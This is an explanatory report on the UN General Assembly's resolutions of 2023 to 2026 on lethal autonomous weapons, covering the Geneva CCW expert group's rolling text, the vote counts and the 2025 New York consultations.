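# UN General Assembly resolutions and New York consultations on autonomous weapons

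## The Geneva talks and the call for a treaty by 2026

The United Nations General Assembly has adopted a resolution every year since December 2023 on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the UN's name for weapons that find and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Austria has led the effort. The resolutions are not binding, but they matter because any one government can block a decision in the older Geneva talks, whereas the Assembly decides by majority and gives every UN member a vote.

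### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Navies have for decades mounted such weapons on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. The crew switches the system on, and when its radar detects a fast object heading for the ship, the gun fires without anyone approving the shot. At a press briefing in August 2026, Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gave ship-defence weapons as an example of autonomous weapons. He added that long-used weapons of this kind had led to combatant casualties, according to the record published by UN Geneva (2026).

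The pilot of a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, may be thousands of kilometres away but still watches the camera feed, chooses the target and releases the weapon. Gisel pointed out that a number of weapons can run either by remote control or autonomously. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous.

No definition of autonomous weapons is legally binding. The closest to an agreed definition is the working description in the Geneva negotiating draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a system still counts if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand. For example, a weapon sent to find and destroy any tank in a given valley is autonomous even though a commander chose the valley and the type of target. A system also counts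 if someone can use it without killing anybody.

News reports have contradicted each other because the term "autonomous weapons" is used loosely. On 25 August 2026, Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, reported for the Associated Press that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The same day, Larson (2026), in the AFP report *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, quoted Gisel as saying that armed forces were already using them there. Gisel's fuller answer at the briefing resolves the contradiction. Autonomous weapons are in use, but he knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous one had targeted human beings.

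### The convention and its expert group

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), explains that the convention itself contains only general provisions and that its five protocols contain the prohibitions. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and unexploded munitions. Any party may propose another protocol, so one on autonomous weapons would need no new treaty framework. States set a precedent in 1995 when they outlawed blinding lasers before anyone had used them.

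The convention has 128 parties, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, so more than sixty UN members are not parties to it.

In 2016 the CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts to take over from the informal talks, and it began work in 2017. All CCW parties belong to the group, and according to UNODA, other states, international organisations, civil society and academics may also attend.

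The group adopts its reports by consensus, so in practice one determined delegation can remove a phrase or block a decision. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe a case from 2019 in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Most states wanted to refer to "human control" over weapons, but the United States objected that "control" was open to conflicting readings and preferred "human judgement". At its insistence, the group cut "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the final report, although earlier reports had used it. In May 2023 Russia used its leverage to have observer states, international organisations and civil society ejected on the last day of the meeting, according to *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) by Article 36, a British campaign group.

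The eleven guiding principles of 2019 give a fair idea of what such a body can agree on. The group settled ten of them in 2018 and added one the next year, and the CCW parties endorsed all eleven in November 2019. Much of the text restates existing law. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to all weapons. It includes the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. States must check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Under the more practical principles, states should guard against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, build risk assessment into design and testing, and avoid talking about machines as if they were people.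 Other principles protect interests. States should consider how the technology might help them comply with IHL, should not hamper peaceful uses of it, and should regard the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for the subject, though the text does not call it the only one. Under the principle added in 2019, human–machine interaction should ensure lawful use, but its "quality and extent" depend on the circumstances.

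None of the eleven forbids a weapon.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate. They had previously asked it to work out "possible measures". The new task, set out in the UN's *Final report* (2023) of their annual meeting, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration with no legal force, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept the wording. The parties gave the group ten days of meetings a year, asked it to finish preferably before the end of 2025, and required a report to the Seventh Review Conference, the convention's five-yearly review, due in 2026. Consensus was weak even then, and the same meeting could not agree to confirm its own rules of procedure.

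This mandate led to the rolling text, a draft of the elements that the group's Dutch chair has revised from session to session since 2024. The version of 18 December 2025 is provisional throughout, since nothing in it has consensus until everything does. Its main prohibitions would bar states from using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. These add little, because IHL already prohibits such weapons whatever their technology. The text would also ban the use of LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. This is closer to a new rule, although it is tied to what IHL requires in the circumstances.

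The more practical part of the draft lists measures that states "should" take to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They would limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. They would also prevent a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning while in use, and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. The quoted phrase sidesteps the 2019 dispute by including both the American "judgement" and the majority's "control".

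UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) mentions that states are still divided over the scope of the prohibitions and the choice between legal and political measures, which are the two most important questions. Support for the draft has nevertheless grown. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, that had accepted the text as a basis for negotiations by 4 September 2026. Some of the 76 have not yet said that the result should be binding.

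### What an Assembly resolution can do

The process is simpler in New York. One or more states table a draft in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where all 193 UN members sit. The sponsors negotiate the wording and collect co-sponsors, and the committee votes, usually in late October or early November. The full Assembly votes on the committee's recommendation some weeks later. States can vote for, against or abstain, and none has a veto at either stage.

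Under the UN Charter, however, the Assembly can only recommend action to states on a matter like this one, so a government that votes for a resolution on autonomous weapons takes on no legal duty by doing so. But the Assembly can direct the UN's own work, for example by instructing the Secretary-General to gather states' views and write a report. It can also keep a subject on its agenda, convene a meeting, or call a treaty conference, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, though the resulting treaty binds only the states that join it. The first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, led to a 2024 report by the Secretary-General, who used its conclusion to repeat his demand for a treaty by 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*.

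In October 2023, before the vote on Austria's first draft resolution, Human Rights Watch argued that states from every region could contribute in the General Assembly and take up ethics, proliferation and international security, which earlier discussions had overlooked.

### The joint call of October 2023

The 2026 deadline comes from *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief that UN Secretary-General António Guterres published in July 2023. In it he called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable" and recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. He said it should prohibit LAWS that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with IHL, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Diplomats call this combination the two-tier approach. The "and" in the first tier is awkward because,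 read literally, the ban would not cover a system with no human oversight as long as someone can use it lawfully.

On 5 October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, issued a broader joint appeal, which the ICRC published in full as *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*. They described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as "a moral line that we must not cross" and wanted international law to prohibit machines with "the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". They also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects. For all other autonomous weapons, they sought limits on where, when and for how long armed forces use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force. These weapons would also require effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch them off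 in time.

They argued that governments may enter conflicts more readily, and escalate them unintentionally, if autonomous weapons seem to lower the risk to soldiers and civilians. They also pointed to the growing availability of robotics and AI, and to warnings from scientists and industry leaders. Their legal argument was more modest and probably stronger. Existing law already prohibits some weapons and restricts the use of all others, but without a specific agreement states can disagree about how those general rules apply to autonomous weapons. A treaty would settle how the rules apply before the weapons cause harm.

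The appeal is least convincing on machine learning, which Guterres and Spoljaric called "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Developers commonly finish training a model before deployment, and such a model does not rewrite itself in the field. It can still behave in ways its operators did not foresee, which is a sounder reason for concern. The Geneva drafters later targeted a narrower category, systems that alter their own mission parameters during use.

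Guterres and Spoljaric called on world leaders to launch negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". The ICRC's page and UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* carry identical wording. Later summaries have often left out the call to conclude. Prensa Latina, the Cuban news agency, reported a call to launch negotiations by 2026, and even Spoljaric (2025), in *Preserving human control over the use of force*, a speech to the New York consultations of May 2025, recalled it as an appeal to "launch negotiations". The omission favours the diplomats, since a process that only began in 2026 would meet the weaker version but miss the actual deadline by years. "By 2026" is itself slightly vague. Delegates at a UN side event in October 2025 took it to mean the end of that year, the latest date the phrase allows.

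### The renewed appeal of August 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their call on 25 August 2026, with four months of the year left and no negotiations under way. In the text published by the ICRC, they wrote that their fundamental concerns were unchanged "but the risks have intensified". They said that weapons technology had advanced at record speed, that the gap between what it could do and what the law regulated had widened, and that a race towards greater autonomy was "well underway". They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing" the moral line they had described in 2023.

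Their request had also changed. They wrote that "negotiations must begin now" but gave no date for finishing them. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapons controls*, a news item on the appeal, describes a renewed "deadline-driven push", but the appeal now urges speed only in starting negotiations. Mélanie Régimbal, who runs the Geneva branch of UNODA, told reporters that the process was unlikely to happen overnight.

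In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric had mentioned the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly as sources of groundwork without choosing among them. Now they called the CCW's Review Conference in November "the clearest path available" to a decision to negotiate a binding treaty. They also credited states with significant progress on "the human judgment and control required", a phrase close to the language of the rolling text.

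They again asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" but no longer spelled them out, and they dropped the passage on machine learning. Gisel told journalists that the ICRC wanted to ban only two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict, and those that directly target human beings. The rolling text of December 2025 goes some way towards the first ban. It has no equivalent of the second, although it recommends restricting LAWS to "military objects".

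The ICRC's own timetable had already slipped. Its working paper for the expert group's final session, which opened six days after the appeal, asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. At the Review Conference, states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, after some refused the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They left open whether the instrument would be binding.

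## The resolutions of 2023 to 2026 and the votes on them

In October 2022 Austria read out a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The statement required no vote and no action by the UN, but it gave Austria a ready group of supporters for the draft resolution it introduced a year later. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty, a cross-regional group of states developed the text through consultations in Geneva and New York. The Netherlands, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago had also helped prepare for the resolution by each hosting a conference in 2023 on autonomous weapons or on military technology more broadly.

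### 2023: a request for a report

A UN resolution begins with a preamble giving background and reasons, followed by numbered operative paragraphs containing the Assembly's requests and decisions. The first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), has four operative paragraphs. Diplomats call it 78/241 because it was the 241st resolution of the Assembly's 78th session.

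In the first paragraph the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular through" the Geneva expert group. In the second and third it asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report back the following year. In the fourth it put the subject on the agenda of the next session. This is routine, but it gave the sponsors a fixed occasion to introduce another text, and they have done so every year since.

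The Assembly did not mention a legally binding instrument in resolution 78/241. Guterres had called for one five months earlier in *A New Agenda for Peace*, but the Assembly only recognised his "efforts" under that initiative. It also acknowledged that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances, a point it repeated in 2025.

### 2024: a date for Geneva and a meeting in New York

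The second resolution, 79/62 of 2 December 2024, had more practical effect. The Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls for a two-tier treaty and asked the Geneva group to finish its work preferably by the end of 2025, a date the CCW parties had already set themselves.

The main new step was the Assembly's decision to convene two days of open consultations in New York in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes them as the first talks on the subject to include all states. The Assembly did not give the consultations power to negotiate.

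### 2025: "with a view to future negotiations"

Caroline Wörgötter, an Austrian diplomat, introduced the third draft on 24 October 2025. She told the First Committee that a legal framework with "clear red lines" remained a priority for Austria (Republic of Austria, 2025). She described the draft more modestly, as stressing urgency and encouraging the Geneva group to make progress.

The Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, on 1 December 2025. In paragraph 1 it encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" on the full range of concerns but provided for no meeting, date or report, so the New York consultations had no successor. In paragraph 2 it stressed the need to deal with autonomous weapons "in the context of the objectives and purpose" of the CCW, and to bring more states into that convention. This wording is loose, because a treaty negotiated elsewhere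 could also serve the CCW's objectives.

The dispute among states was over paragraph 3, which calls on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly did not specify when those negotiations should start, where they should take place, or whether their result should be binding. Paragraph 4 put the item on the agenda for 2026.

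The Assembly has used much plainer wording when it wanted a treaty. In December 2016 it decided to convene a conference the next year to negotiate a binding ban on nuclear weapons. None of Austria's three resolutions on autonomous weapons contains such a decision. The 2016 resolution passed by 113 votes to 35, whereas each of Austria's has won more than 150 votes, probably in part because they commit their supporters to so little.

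### Changes in the wording

The texts became somewhat firmer between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 the Assembly expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation. In 2025 it added miscalculation, escalation and the worsening of humanitarian crises, and reaffirmed the existing ban on using weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. The Assembly had only asked states for their views on the human role in 2023. Two years later it stressed the "importance of the role of humans in the use of force" in ensuring responsibility and accountability, but still stopped well short of requiring human control.

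Unlike resolution 78/241, the 2025 preamble notes the Secretary-General's calls to begin negotiating a binding instrument. It omits his 2026 deadline, which was then only a year away. The sentence that notes his calls also includes his remark that the Geneva work was "moving in the right direction", so supporters and opponents of a treaty could each quote part of it.

In 2023 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, "in particular" the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. The 2024 text added international criminal law, under which courts try individuals for war crimes, but the drafters had removed it by 2025. The 2025 list opens with "including", so the omission does not imply that criminal law is irrelevant. More likely, at least one government objected to naming it.

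### Who sponsored the 2025 text

Austria and 20 other states sponsored the draft of October 2025, among them Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Ten more joined later, including Colombia, Armenia and the State of Palestine. None of the sponsors is a nuclear-armed state. The full list is in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), which the UN Secretariat compiled.

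The UN digital library's record for General Assembly resolution 80/57 lists Russia and China among twelve "additional sponsors". This is almost certainly a filing error, and the names probably belong to another text. Russia voted against the draft in committee and China abstained. Four of the twelve (Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela) had sponsored it from the start, so they could not have joined later. The library also cites the Assembly's 51st meeting as its source for the names, but the Assembly adopted the resolution at its 52nd.

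### The results

The table gives the votes on each resolution in the First Committee and in the full Assembly, or plenary.

| Resolution | Stage | Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | First Committee | 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 78/241 | Plenary | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 |
| 79/62 | First Committee | 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
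| 79/62 | Plenary | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 80/57 | First Committee | 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 24 |
| 80/57 | Plenary | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 |

The number of votes in favour is a poor guide to changes in support because it depends so much on attendance. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) highlighted the "record number" of 166 in December 2024. That was the highest count of the six votes but the lowest share, with about 90% of participating states voting yes, compared with 91% in the 2023 plenary and 93% in the 2025 plenary. According to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on a discussion forum, the five extra votes since the committee stage came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. None of these states is a leading military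 power or a prominent opponent of a treaty, so their votes did not change the politics of the issue.

Attendance also explains the apparent drop in support in December 2023, from 164 votes in committee to 152 in the plenary. The UN General Assembly's roll call shows that 26 states did not vote, many of them small island or African states with few diplomats in New York. The vote took place at a resumed meeting on the Friday before Christmas. It may have come so late because resolution 78/241 ordered a report, and the Assembly usually holds back texts that cost money until its budget committee has examined them. In 2025, by contrast, the plenary dealt with the resolution on the morning of 1 December, along with more than sixty other First Committee texts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

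The 26 states absent in December 2023 do not seem to have stayed away because they opposed the resolution. Fifteen of them voted for the 2025 text in committee, and the other eleven did not vote. Sierra Leone, one of the 26, had become one of the main sponsors.

### Opponents and abstainers

Belarus and Russia have voted against all three resolutions. In the First Committee in 2023, India, Mali and Niger joined them, while China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. In the plenary vote, Niger abstained instead of voting against, and Madagascar and South Sudan also abstained.

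In 2024 North Korea joined the countries voting no, while India and Mali left that group. India abstained, as did Poland, Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states. The six European countries had voted yes in 2023 along with most of Europe, so their abstentions were a real loss for the sponsors.

In the 2025 committee vote, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. Romania and the Baltic states returned to voting yes, while Ukraine did not vote. In the plenary, the resolution gained eight votes in favour, with one more vote against and one fewer abstention than in committee.

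Eleven states voted differently in committee in 2025 from how they had voted in the plenary in 2023:

| State | December 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against |
| Israel | Abstained | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against |
| Argentina | For | Abstained |
| Burundi | For | Abstained |
| Nicaragua | For | Abstained |
| Poland | For | Abstained |
| India | Against | For |
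| Mali | Against | For |
| Niger | Abstained | For |
| United Arab Emirates | Abstained | For |

The most important change was by the United States, which voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 although it had never been enthusiastic about a treaty. After the change of administration in January 2025, it voted against the third resolution, which asked for less than the second, so the wording alone cannot explain the switch. The United States was also voting against much else. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that both countries opposed two other texts on 6 November 2025, one on military AI in general and one on AI in nuclear command systems. At the same session, the United States cast the only vote against the annual resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty.

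India moved in the opposite direction, voting no in 2023, abstaining in 2024 and voting yes in 2025. That was a considerable gain for the sponsors, but India's votes on individual paragraphs show that it still did not support negotiations.

### The paragraph votes of 2025

Any state can ask the committee to vote on a single paragraph before it votes on the whole text. Governments use these votes to record an objection without opposing the entire resolution. In November 2025 the committee held eleven such votes on Austria's draft, and they show more about the disagreement than the final count does.

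Paragraph 3, which refers to future negotiations, passed by 135 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions. Argentina, Belarus, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against it. Eight states abstained on it but voted for the resolution as a whole: India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea. Their votes, which count towards the total of 156 in favour, are therefore weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they appear. Britain, France and Germany voted for both the paragraph and the whole resolution. But the paragraph does not specify what kind of instrument states would negotiate, so voting for it does not amount to backing a binding one.

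The preamble's sentence on the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty received no more support, with 135 votes in favour, 3 against and 14 abstentions. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. India voted for this sentence, which only notes what Guterres wants, although it would not endorse the mention of negotiations in paragraph 3. Japan and South Korea abstained in both votes.

The United States was willing to discuss the risks of autonomous weapons in general terms but not to let the Assembly build a process around them. It supported the paragraphs on the application of international law, the dangers of an arms race and escalation, and the need for a comprehensive multilateral approach. It voted against those on the Secretary-General's calls, future negotiations and keeping the item on the Assembly's agenda. It was also the only country to oppose the paragraph that recalled the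 Secretary-General's report and welcomed the New York consultations.

Russia did not support any of the eleven paragraphs. It cast the only vote against the opening line, which merely recalls the resolutions of 2023 and 2024. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained on all eleven, including the statement that international law applies to autonomous weapons, which 140 states supported and none opposed.

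Poland's votes are harder to interpret. It voted for the paragraph on future negotiations but abstained on the resolution as a whole, on the Secretary-General's calls and on keeping the subject on the agenda. It seems to accept negotiations in Geneva but to be wary of the Assembly's role.

No state asked for a separate vote on the preamble's paragraph about the role of humans in the use of force, the paragraph praising the Geneva group's rolling text, or the one on the objectives and purpose of the CCW. Even governments that opposed the resolution apparently saw little to gain from contesting those points.

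### The vote of October 2026

The First Committee approved a fourth resolution in October 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in the 2025 committee vote and one fewer than in the 2023 committee vote.

The plenary took up each of the three earlier texts in December. On 16 November, Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over observers' rights had disrupted the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva. The conference decides by consensus, so the 163 votes in New York gave the treaty's supporters no way to override Russia.

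## The Secretary-General's report and the New York consultations

### How the UN gathered the views

Resolution 78/241 required the Secretary-General to ask for views on autonomous weapons, but replies were voluntary. On 1 February 2024 UNODA sent a diplomatic note to every UN member and observer state and wrote to the other groups the resolution named. It reproduced every reply that arrived by 25 May and promised to post later ones on its website. The resulting report, document A/79/88, came out on 6 August 2024, according to Arms Control Today.

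The report is 179 pages long. The summary of states' views and the Secretary-General's conclusions fill about 15 pages, and two annexes reproduce the replies. The first annex has 43 replies from individual states, joint texts from groups of 22 and 14 states, and a reply from the European Union. The second has one reply from the ICRC and 28 from civil society organisations. UNODA had invited industry to contribute, but no arms manufacturer or technology company is listed among the respondents. The summary covers only what governments wrote, so it includes an argument from the second annex only if a state also made it.

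Published counts of the replies differ. Arms Control Today counts 73 states, which matches the number of UN members that replied alone, in a group or through the EU. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) counts 91 replies, 49 of them from individual states. It includes governments such as Brazil, Chile, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose own replies are not in the annex.

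### What states wrote

The summary names almost no states. UN officials attributed opinions to "many States" or "several States", or wrote that "the view was expressed", without explaining how many governments each phrase stands for. Readers have to look in the annex to find out who holds a view.

Several states thought they could start negotiating a treaty without first agreeing on a definition. States also disagreed about the word "lethal". Austria wanted to drop it because IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, while China argued that leaving it out would confuse the subject and delay the talks. Several governments wanted to exclude certain air and missile defences, arguing that these are defensive and follow fixed rules rather than probabilities. Such an exclusion could cover the ship-defence weapons that the ICRC counts as autonomous. Cuba wanted rules for semi-autonomous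 weapons too, including drones.

Many states wanted humans to keep control over the use of force. They wrote that this would require limits and an off switch like those in the rolling text, and that commanders would also need to understand the weapon and the setting and be able to change the weapon's mission. Several added that human input should not count as control if it makes no real difference to how the system selects or attacks targets. But at least one government considered "meaningful human control" an unhelpful focus and opposed a single standard. According to Stop Killer Robots' summary of its reply, Australia pointed out that IHL contains no express requirement of human control.

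States agreed that existing international law applies to autonomous weapons. They were less sure how to check that a weapon complies, since no rule governs how states conduct the required legal review of a new weapon or obliges them to publish the result. Some respondents said that an unpredictable weapon is also harder to review. Several states cited the Martens clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. They thought that using these weapons without human control would probably violate the clause.

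The security concerns were the most concrete. Like Guterres and Spoljaric in 2023, states worried that governments would go to war more readily, and they added that opposing machines could react to each other and escalate a conflict. Several feared nuclear-armed autonomous systems. The technological concerns states listed were hacking, malfunctions, misread data and algorithmic bias. The humanitarian section is surprisingly thin, with about as much text on the weapons' carbon footprint as on their victims.

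Several states objected on ethical grounds to letting a machine decide to kill a person, and some pointed out that machines lack compassion and moral reasoning. Others thought that applying IHL properly was the best answer to ethical concerns. The possible benefits listed include greater precision, less danger to soldiers, and fewer errors caused by operators' fatigue, distress or "moral, religious and ethical predisposition", although other governments wanted to preserve human moral judgement. In its submission, *Israel’s remarks*, Israel argued that autonomous weapons may serve "both military necessity and humanitarian considerations".

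Many states supported the two-tier approach. Several called for a legally binding instrument, several considered existing law sufficient, and others would accept either a treaty or a political commitment. The more detailed proposals included regular national reports, monitoring, a technical annex that states would keep up to date, and a moratorium on development until an instrument is in place.

### The Secretary-General's conclusions

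Guterres's own conclusions take up the last six paragraphs before the annexes. He found "widespread recognition that human control is essential". That is a fair reading of the replies, although governments meant different things by control. He then repeated his call for a two-tier treaty by 2026.

The Secretary-General recommended a treaty and did not claim that his survey of governments had found support for one. However, his conclusions do not mention that several governments saw no need for new law. The summary uses "several" both for these governments and for those that wanted new law, so it does not show how large either group was.

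His procedural advice was more cautious. He urged the CCW parties to finish the Geneva expert group's work quickly, and asked other states to attend as observers and consider joining the convention. He also encouraged the Assembly to keep discussing the subject and suggested that states "could consider holding informal consultations" on the report. The Assembly took up that suggestion in resolution 79/62.

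### How far the replies represent 193 states

The replies are good evidence of what particular governments were willing to put in writing in early 2024, but not of world opinion. Of the UN's 193 members, 120 are not represented in the report, whether individually, in a group or through the EU. Only four African states are represented: Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone replied individually, and Nigeria joined a group. Iran, Türkiye and Ukraine are absent. Silence may reflect opposition, lack of interest or a small foreign ministry with other priorities, and the report does not show which.

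Stop Killer Robots found clear support for a binding instrument in 35 of the 58 submissions from states and groups of states. It also found that 27 submissions treated the CCW as the preferable or an appropriate forum, and that 12 mentioned a ban on weapons that target people. A tally of submissions can count the same government three times, because Costa Rica and Guatemala each sent their own reply and appear in both joint texts.

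The replies can become outdated when governments change. The 22 Ibero-American states' joint submission was a communiqué from their March 2023 summit, written nine months before the Assembly asked for views. It called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. Argentina was among those states, yet by November 2025 it opposed even a mention of future negotiations. The United States replied in 2024 and reversed its vote the next year under a new administration.

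### The meeting of May 2025

The Assembly worded its mandate for the New York consultations to avoid competing with the expert group in Geneva. According to UNODA's page on the meeting, states were to consider the Secretary-General's report "in full complementarity with" the group and in a way that helped it fulfil its own mandate. They could also take up proposals that the group had not discussed in detail. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's director of disarmament, regretted that the Assembly had authorised only two days of consultations.

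The meeting opened on 12 May with the *Secretary-General's video message to the informal consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Guterres, 2025), which repeated his 2026 deadline. The published text of ICRC president Spoljaric's message gives no date, although campaigners reported that she had also repeated the deadline. She called the rolling text "a sound basis for negotiations" and asked delegates to consider what would happen if armed groups acquired autonomous weapons or police forces used them. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, urged all UN members to help write the rules "regardless of size or technological capability".

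In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, his briefing as chair of the Geneva expert group, Robert in den Bosch said the group had left some subjects aside because it had a narrow mandate, few meeting days and a strong sense of urgency. He said it was still trying to settle, for example, whether an operator taking a device out of its box before use counts as human intervention. His own answer was "probably not", but he said states had yet to agree where to draw the line.

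The table shows the working sessions. The numbers of states come from the speakers' list in *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), compiled by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

| Date | Subject | Invited speakers | States that spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | The Geneva talks | Chair of the expert group | 22 |
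| 12 May | The Secretary-General's report | UNODA; Stop Killer Robots | 3 |
| 12 May | Law | UN human rights office; Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 9 |
| 12 May | Humanitarian concerns | UN humanitarian office; ICRC | 9 |
| 13 May | Security | UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR); UN Office on Drugs and Crime | 15 |
| 13 May | Technology | A French computing institute's centre in Chile; UNIDIR | 8 |
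| 13 May | Ethics | Academics from Britain and China | 10 |
| 13 May | Regional conferences and other initiatives | None | 7 |

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, presented the second annex. Its *Speech Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SGs report* (2025) is a convenient but hardly neutral guide to the 29 replies from respondents other than governments, which include the coalition's own.

According to Human Rights Watch's press release *UN* (2025), officials from 96 states attended the New York consultations, along with UN agencies, the ICRC and non-governmental organisations. At least two dozen of these states were not parties to the CCW, including Egypt and Nigeria, which have signed the convention but not ratified it, and Indonesia and Iran, which have not joined. They took part on the same terms as everyone else, although they could only observe in Geneva.

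In *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2025) describes at least 96 states as "participating actively". That is generous, since only 39 appear on the organisation's own speakers' list. Some of the others joined a statement that Australia delivered on behalf of 21 states, which saw the meeting mainly as a chance to tell other governments about the work in Geneva.

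The speakers' list also shows a serious weakness of the consultations. The states most likely to build these weapons contributed very little to the five new sessions, which covered law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology and ethics. The United States, China, India, Pakistan and Israel all spoke after the chair's briefing on the Geneva talks, but none of them spoke in these five sessions. Russia, which spoke on law, was the only nuclear-armed state to speak in any of them.

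### Human rights and policing

The Geneva expert group works within the CCW, which deals with armed conflict. But police forces and border guards could also use autonomous weapons, and the law on their use of force is stricter. Soldiers in war may generally attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, while police may generally use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, which requires a judgement about the person in front of them.

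In the session on law, Algeria argued that autonomous weapons "fundamentally challenge the right to life by removing human judgement from lethal force decisions". Human Rights Watch reported that El Salvador and Ireland expressed similar concerns. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among those that asked who would be legally responsible for an unlawful killing. Prosecutors may struggle to convict an operator for a machine's unpredictable actions, and victims would face legal obstacles if they sued the programmer or developer.

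According to Acheson, a few delegations replied that states needed only to implement IHL faithfully. That may be reasonable for warfare, but it does not address the concern about policing, because IHL does not apply to ordinary police work. Extending an instrument to the police would make it more complete but harder to negotiate, since it would touch on internal security.

### Bias in data

Costa Rica warned that algorithmic bias "risks encoding our worst human prejudices" into systems that make life-and-death decisions. Malawi feared killings driven by hatred "based on skin colour, gender, race". A system trained mainly on images of one population may misidentify people from another, and in a weapon that error could be fatal.

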